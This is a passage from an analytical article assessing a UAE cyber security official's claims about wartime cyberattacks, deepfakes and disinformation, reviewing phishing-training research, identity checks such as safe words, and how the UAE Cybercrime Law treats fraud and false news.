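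Al Kuwaiti blamed Iran and networks linked to the IRGC for some of the attacks. The April description was "groups and sympathisers", but Geo News now reported more than 40 "terrorist organisations". Al Bayan, reporting on his appearance in Ajman that week, gave the same number but called them "entities or organisations". Al Kuwaiti had said in September that AI makes it hard to tell whether a state or an individual is behind some attacks. He may have good intelligence on these groups, but none of these reports explains how the UAE identified them. Al Bayan also doesn't explain how the authorities found the more than 200 accounts, on X, Instagram and elsewhere, that he accused of spreading rumours, or how many belonged to foreign networks.

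### Why his attack counts do not measure disinformation

Al Kuwaiti often cites the number of cyberattacks per day. Khaleej Times quotes him saying it rose from about 200,000 before the war to about 600,000 by April, and Salem reports 500,000 for the early days. It was 640,000 on one Tuesday in September, according to The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026). In an interview with Dubai Eye 103.8, he gave a daily average of 600,000 to 800,000 since 28 February but did not say how many came from Iran.

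These figures cover attacks on computer systems. Khaleej Times lists floods of traffic that overload a website, ransomware, data breaches and leaks, wiper malware and the defacement of websites. The Burj Khalifa video would not be counted, however many people watched it, because publishing it didn't require an attack on a system in the UAE. The false ministry text might not be counted either. A group can also invent a leak without breaking into anything. A hack like the one in 2023, which reached viewers in three countries, might count as a single attack.

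The totals are a poor measure even of harm to computers. Al Kuwaiti told Dubai Eye that the attacks range from minor ones to wipers, and a wiper that destroys a hospital's records presumably counts the same as a failed probe of a website. Iqbal reports that he has also said more than 85% of cyber threats begin with a wrong click by an ordinary user. That share probably doesn't apply to the daily count of 640,000, since it would mean people in the UAE make over half a million such clicks a day. Most of the 640,000 were probably automated attempts that didn't depend on a person.

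The tripling may still reflect a real surge, if the Council counted the same way before and during the war. Andy Piazza of the security company Palo Alto Networks told CNN that Iran's own activity was at first "significantly hindered" because internet connectivity in the country had fallen to between 1% and 4%. That fits Al Kuwaiti's account that proxies outside Iran continued the attacks. But to measure disinformation, he would have to publish different figures, such as how many false items the authorities found, how many people saw them and how long corrections took.

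### "100 per cent secure"

The wiper attacks that Al Kuwaiti described on the spring podcast are evidence against his claim there that UAE cyberspace is "100 per cent secure". Attacks on web servers in early March are further evidence against it. According to Salem, they disrupted banking systems in the UAE and Bahrain and halted financial transactions. Al Kuwaiti himself said in his April speech that some sectors, particularly financial services, had recovered within 24 hours, which means that something had disrupted them.

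He may have meant that the defences prevented lasting damage. A one-day recovery during a war would be a respectable result, but it would show resilience rather than complete security, because customers would have been unable to make payments in the meantime. In September he disclosed a more serious case, in which a hacker broke into a private company that supports a government sector, reached its systems and data, and demanded $5 million, according to Khalil (2026), in *مخترق يتصل برئيس "الأمن السيبراني" ويطلب 5 ملايين دولار*. Emarat Al Youm reports that the defenders protected the data from destruction.

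Officials have a reason to sound confident in wartime. Paolo Napolitano, also of Dragonfly, told CNN that Iran's campaigns mainly aimed to spread fear and uncertainty in the Gulf and show that local authorities could not cope. Admitting that the banks had stopped working would have helped Iran do that. But the government also needs people to believe it when it says that a text message is fake or that the Burj Khalifa is still standing. Bank customers who could not make payments in March had reason to doubt the official account.

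## Which remedies does he point to, and how well do they work?

At the end of his January article, Al Kuwaiti asks for public awareness, prompt reporting of suspicious material, software that finds and removes fakes, better security in companies, clear regulation and a larger role for digital platforms. In speeches and interviews, he mostly emphasizes awareness.

### The "first line of defence"

Al Kuwaiti told Christou at Gitex in October 2025, "We need the people to be our first line of defence." Eleven months later, at GISEC, he said the first line was "still the community", according to Iqbal. He has also said that more than 85% of threats begin with a wrong click. If that figure is right, teaching people to avoid such clicks would be the obvious remedy.

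The Council's main tool for this is Cyber Pulse, a social media campaign that was in its second year in January 2026. Aletihad says the campaign aims to strengthen cybersecurity culture among families and individuals. According to Dubai Eye 103.8, it advises people to avoid unverified links, turn on multi-factor authentication, use security software and check messages for inconsistencies or errors. In a separate warning about deepfakes in November 2025, the Council told people not to repost doubtful material and to check anything attributed to a public figure or national institution against official sources, according to Ata in *UAE cybersecurity council warns against deepfakes*.

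Some of this advice is much better than the rest. Multi-factor authentication makes a user prove her identity in a second way, such as with a code on her phone, so a criminal can't get into her account with a stolen password alone. It protects people who have typed their password into a fake login page, unless the criminal also talks them into reading out the code. But it doesn't stop an employee from logging in normally and paying the wrong person. Looking for errors is the weakest advice on the list because it only works when the criminal makes them.

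Schools are the longer-term part of the plan. In 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai, announced that government schools would teach AI at every stage, and Al Kuwaiti cited cyber threats as a key reason. By September 2026 he said the curriculums had "already embedded so many things in the cyber domain". Lessons can hold pupils' attention for longer than a social media post, but they reach people like the 67-year-old retired man only if their grandchildren pass them on.

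### A trial of phishing training

The best test of whether training makes people harder to fool was run at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 of its employees through eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a phishing link landed on a training page. The page either gave general tips or discussed the email the person had just fallen for, and each kind came in a plain and an interactive version. In the fifth group, the control, people who clicked saw only an error message.

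Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 31% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to the vacation email, which 31.0% of the control group clicked on, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% of the trained groups. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once, so an attacker who needed only one click would probably have got in with or without the training.

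Few people read the training page, which was part of the problem. More than half of visits ended within ten seconds, and less than a quarter of users completed the material. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. But careful people may be more likely to finish an exercise and less likely to click anyway, so the exercise may not have caused the difference.

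The hospital's compulsory annual security course didn't visibly help either. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. Both groups had taken the course, so the comparison can't rule out a small lasting benefit, but it gives no reason to expect much from a refresher.

Other research is more encouraging. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the share of employees who fell for simulated phishing dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then settled at about 4.2%. It attributes a 52% reduction in susceptibility to interactive training. But a fall over time is weaker evidence than a comparison with untrained colleagues, because the later emails may have been easier to recognise. In San Diego, the choice of email alone changed the click rate by 29 percentage points.

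An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021), also found that voluntary training after a click was ineffective. Employees who received it clicked more often than those who didn't. Warnings at the top of suspicious emails did work, and short ones worked as well as detailed ones. Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller study by Lain's team in which training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning people of the consequences of failing another test. The benefit may therefore come mainly from the reminder rather than the lesson.

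That would be fairly good news for Cyber Pulse, whose weekly messages are cheap reminders. But a social media campaign may miss the people most at risk, whereas a hospital can email a reminder to every employee. The Council could test whether its reminders help by sending them to a random half of a group of volunteers, then sending the whole group harmless phishing emails.

### Checking who is calling

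None of these experiments used cloned voices or fake faces, which look harder to spot. Dubai Police's October 2026 study found fakes harder to detect, but it is a foresight study, meant to anticipate risks, and Gulf News' *Dubai Police study warns of deepfake threats to digital security* gives no figures from it on how often fakes fool people.

The study's more original point is that the next problem may be proving that real content is authentic. It recommends checking where a recording came from and whether anyone has changed it. This would reduce the liar's dividend, because a reliable record of a video's origin helps people believe real footage as well as reject fakes.

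Ordinary people can also check identity without judging the picture or sound. Dubai's cyber chief, a different official from Al Kuwaiti, warned the public about deepfakes in September 2026. *Dubai cyber chief urges public to be vigilant over AI-powered deepfake threat* (Abigael, 2026) reports advice to agree "safe words" with family and friends. If a mother gets a call in her son's voice asking for money after a car accident, she can ask for the word. A criminal who cloned the voice from online videos won't know it, however good the clone is. Similarly, before releasing a payment, a company can call the chief executive back on a number it already has.

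A safe word can still fail if a frightened parent forgets to ask for it, or if a criminal has found it in the family's messages. Safe words also don't help with strangers, so they would not have protected Maria from the fake prince. People in her position need someone else to ask, and a call to someone who isn't frightened or in love may do more good than a lesson on how deepfakes work. The UAE government's *Cyber safety and digital security* lists a support line, 80091, where experts advise families on everyday situations.

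### What the Cybercrime Law covers

The main law on all this is the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021), in force since 2 January 2022. It does not mention deepfakes. According to Mondaq's *Combating rumors and cybercrimes*, a 2024 amendment changed Article 21, which concerns terrorist groups and doesn't bear on deepfakes either. Lawyers therefore have to fit deepfakes into existing offences, as Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* explains. These are the most relevant ones:

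| Article | Offence | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Creating a fake website, account or email in another's name | Term not specified | Dh50,000–200,000 |
| 11 | The same, in the name of a government entity | Up to 5 years | Dh200,000–2 million |
| 40 | Fraud by deception or false impersonation | At least 1 year | Dh250,000–1 million |
| 42 | Extortion or threats | Up to 2 years | Dh250,000–500,000 |
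| 43 | Insult or defamation | Term not specified | Dh250,000–500,000 |
| 44 | Altering a recording or photo to defame or insult | At least 1 year | Dh250,000–500,000 |
| 52 | Spreading false news or rumours | At least 1 year, or 2 in a crisis | At least Dh100,000, or Dh200,000 in a crisis |
| 54 | Creating or modifying a bot to spread false data | Up to 2 years | Dh100,000–1 million |

(Baker McKenzie gives the prison term under Article 44 as up to one year, but the official English text has at least one year.)

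The law covers most of the frauds Al Kuwaiti describes. Article 42 covers the blackmail of the retired man, and the law also applies to crimes committed abroad that harm UAE residents. Article 11 would cover a fake ministry account, but it applies less clearly to a phone call in an official's cloned voice, because it mentions only websites, accounts and emails. A caller who obtains money that way still commits fraud under Article 40. Article 44 may also have a gap. It punishes people who "modify or process" a recording or photo, and a defence lawyer might argue that generating a video from a written prompt doesn't alter a recording. Prosecutors could then use Article 43, which has the same maximum fine.

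The definition of false data is usefully broad. It includes material that misleads only because of its context, so it covers a genuine clip with a false date as well as a deepfake.

Oddly, though, the law can punish false news more harshly than fraud. A court can choose between prison and a fine for fraud, but Article 52 requires both for false news. On paper, somebody who forwards a rumour during a war faces at least two years in prison, while somebody who uses a deepfake to steal a pensioner's savings could get only a fine. Prosecutors may, but don't have to, settle a false-news case before it reaches court for at least half the minimum fine.

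### Where the Dh500,000 comes from

In its November 2025 warning about deepfakes, the Council said that people who spread unverified news or take part in online scams could face prison and fines of up to Dh500,000 (about $136,000). Ata reports that the Council cited the Cybercrime Law, but does not specify the article of the law or the amount of the fine.

The Dh500,000 figure doesn't match the offences in the warning. The maximum fine for online fraud is Dh1 million, and Article 52 sets a minimum for false news but no maximum. Dh500,000 is the maximum for defamation and for altering a recording to defame someone, so the Council most likely meant Article 43 or 44. In October 2026, a UAE awareness campaign gave the same maximum for online insults and defamation, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE warns online insults and defamation can lead to fines* (2026).

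Article 25 is another candidate. It allows a fine of up to Dh500,000 and up to five years in prison for publishing material meant to mock or damage the reputation of the state, its institutions or its national public figures. The Council's warning also mentioned protecting the reputation of "national symbols and official institutions". A resident can't tell from the warning whether she could be punished for deceiving people or for offending a public figure.

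### His call for regulation

The Council cited the Cybercrime Law in November 2025, but Al Kuwaiti names no law in the January article or in his reported remarks at Gitex and GISEC. He called for "clear regulatory frameworks" when the Cybercrime Law had been in force for four years, and he doesn't explain what the law lacks.

One UAE rule does mention AI. In September 2025 the UAE Media Council, a separate body, said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval violates media content standards, according to The National's *UAE issues warning over AI deepfake threats*. Ata's *Using AI to create images of public figures* reports that the National Media Authority repeated this a year later. But the rule depends on whether the depiction was approved, not on whether it deceives. An obvious cartoon of a minister needs permission, while the rule doesn't cover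 a convincing fake of an ordinary woman under attack, like the video in the retired man's case. A clearer law on deepfakes would depend on whether the maker meant people to believe the fake was real and whether it could hurt someone.

Al Kuwaiti also wants platforms to monitor fake content and limit its spread. The Cybercrime Law already lets the authorities order people to remove illegal content and platforms to block it, without asking a court first. Anyone who refuses without an acceptable excuse faces a fine of Dh300,000 to Dh1 million. The recipient of an order has three working days to object, and if the authority doesn't answer within a week, the objection fails. A federal court can then hear an appeal in private, but the recipient must still obey the order in the meantime.

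He may want platforms to act before they are ordered to. That makes sense for scams, because a platform can detect the same fake advertisement on hundreds of accounts long before a victim calls the police. It is riskier for political content, because a company that faces a large fine for leaving something up, and no penalty for taking it down, will probably remove plenty of true material as well.

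### False news and true videos

The main objection to the Cybercrime Law is that it covers much more than lies. Article 52 covers reports "contrary to what has been announced officially", and it doesn't expressly require the person to know that a report is false. Suppose an official had announced in March that the banks were working normally, and a customer had posted that her payment had failed. She could have been at risk of prosecution even though her post was true. The definition of "illegal content" is wider still, and includes anything that would reduce public confidence in a government authority, whether or not it is true. Article 55 covers people who publish illegal content for a reward, so as worded it could mean prison for a journalist who is paid for an accurate report on a ministry's mistakes.

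People who pass on a post are liable too. *Spreading Rumors and Fake News in the UAE Is a Criminal Offence*, public advice from the UAE law firm Galadari, tells people to leave news about public affairs to the authorities. This goes much further than Al Kuwaiti's request to let misinformation "stop at you", because it would also stop people from sharing accurate news.

Police arrested dozens of people over war videos, some of which may have been fake, but a person who films a real missile strike isn't lying. Arrests like these can also lead other people to censor themselves. Self-censorship is hard to measure because unwritten posts leave no trace, but it may partly explain why the Dubai influencers' posts were nearly identical.

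The government has a serious counterargument. A false alarm can send crowds into the street during an air raid, and real footage can help an enemy assess a strike, just as hacked cameras can. False accusations also hurt innocent people. According to the news site Nukta, an official described a case in which social media users wrongly linked a local company to a suspect in an alleged Iranian cell, which led to legal complaints and arrests.

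These are good reasons for narrow rules, such as a ban on posting the location of a recent strike or a penalty for inventing an evacuation order, but much weaker reasons for punishing people who contradict an official statement or harm the country's image. Yet the same official said the authorities had removed around 10,000 TikTok accounts that they accused of using AI-generated content and videos to damage the UAE's image or spread misleading narratives. Without examples of the posts, outsiders can't tell how many contained anything false.

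The broad rules may even make disinformation harder to fight. Eyewitness videos helped journalists after the Minab school strike, but Dubai residents who are afraid to share their footage can't help disprove a fake video of the Burj Khalifa that way. The UAE police can also enforce the law much more easily against those residents than against the foreign groups Al Kuwaiti blames, most of whose members are beyond their reach.
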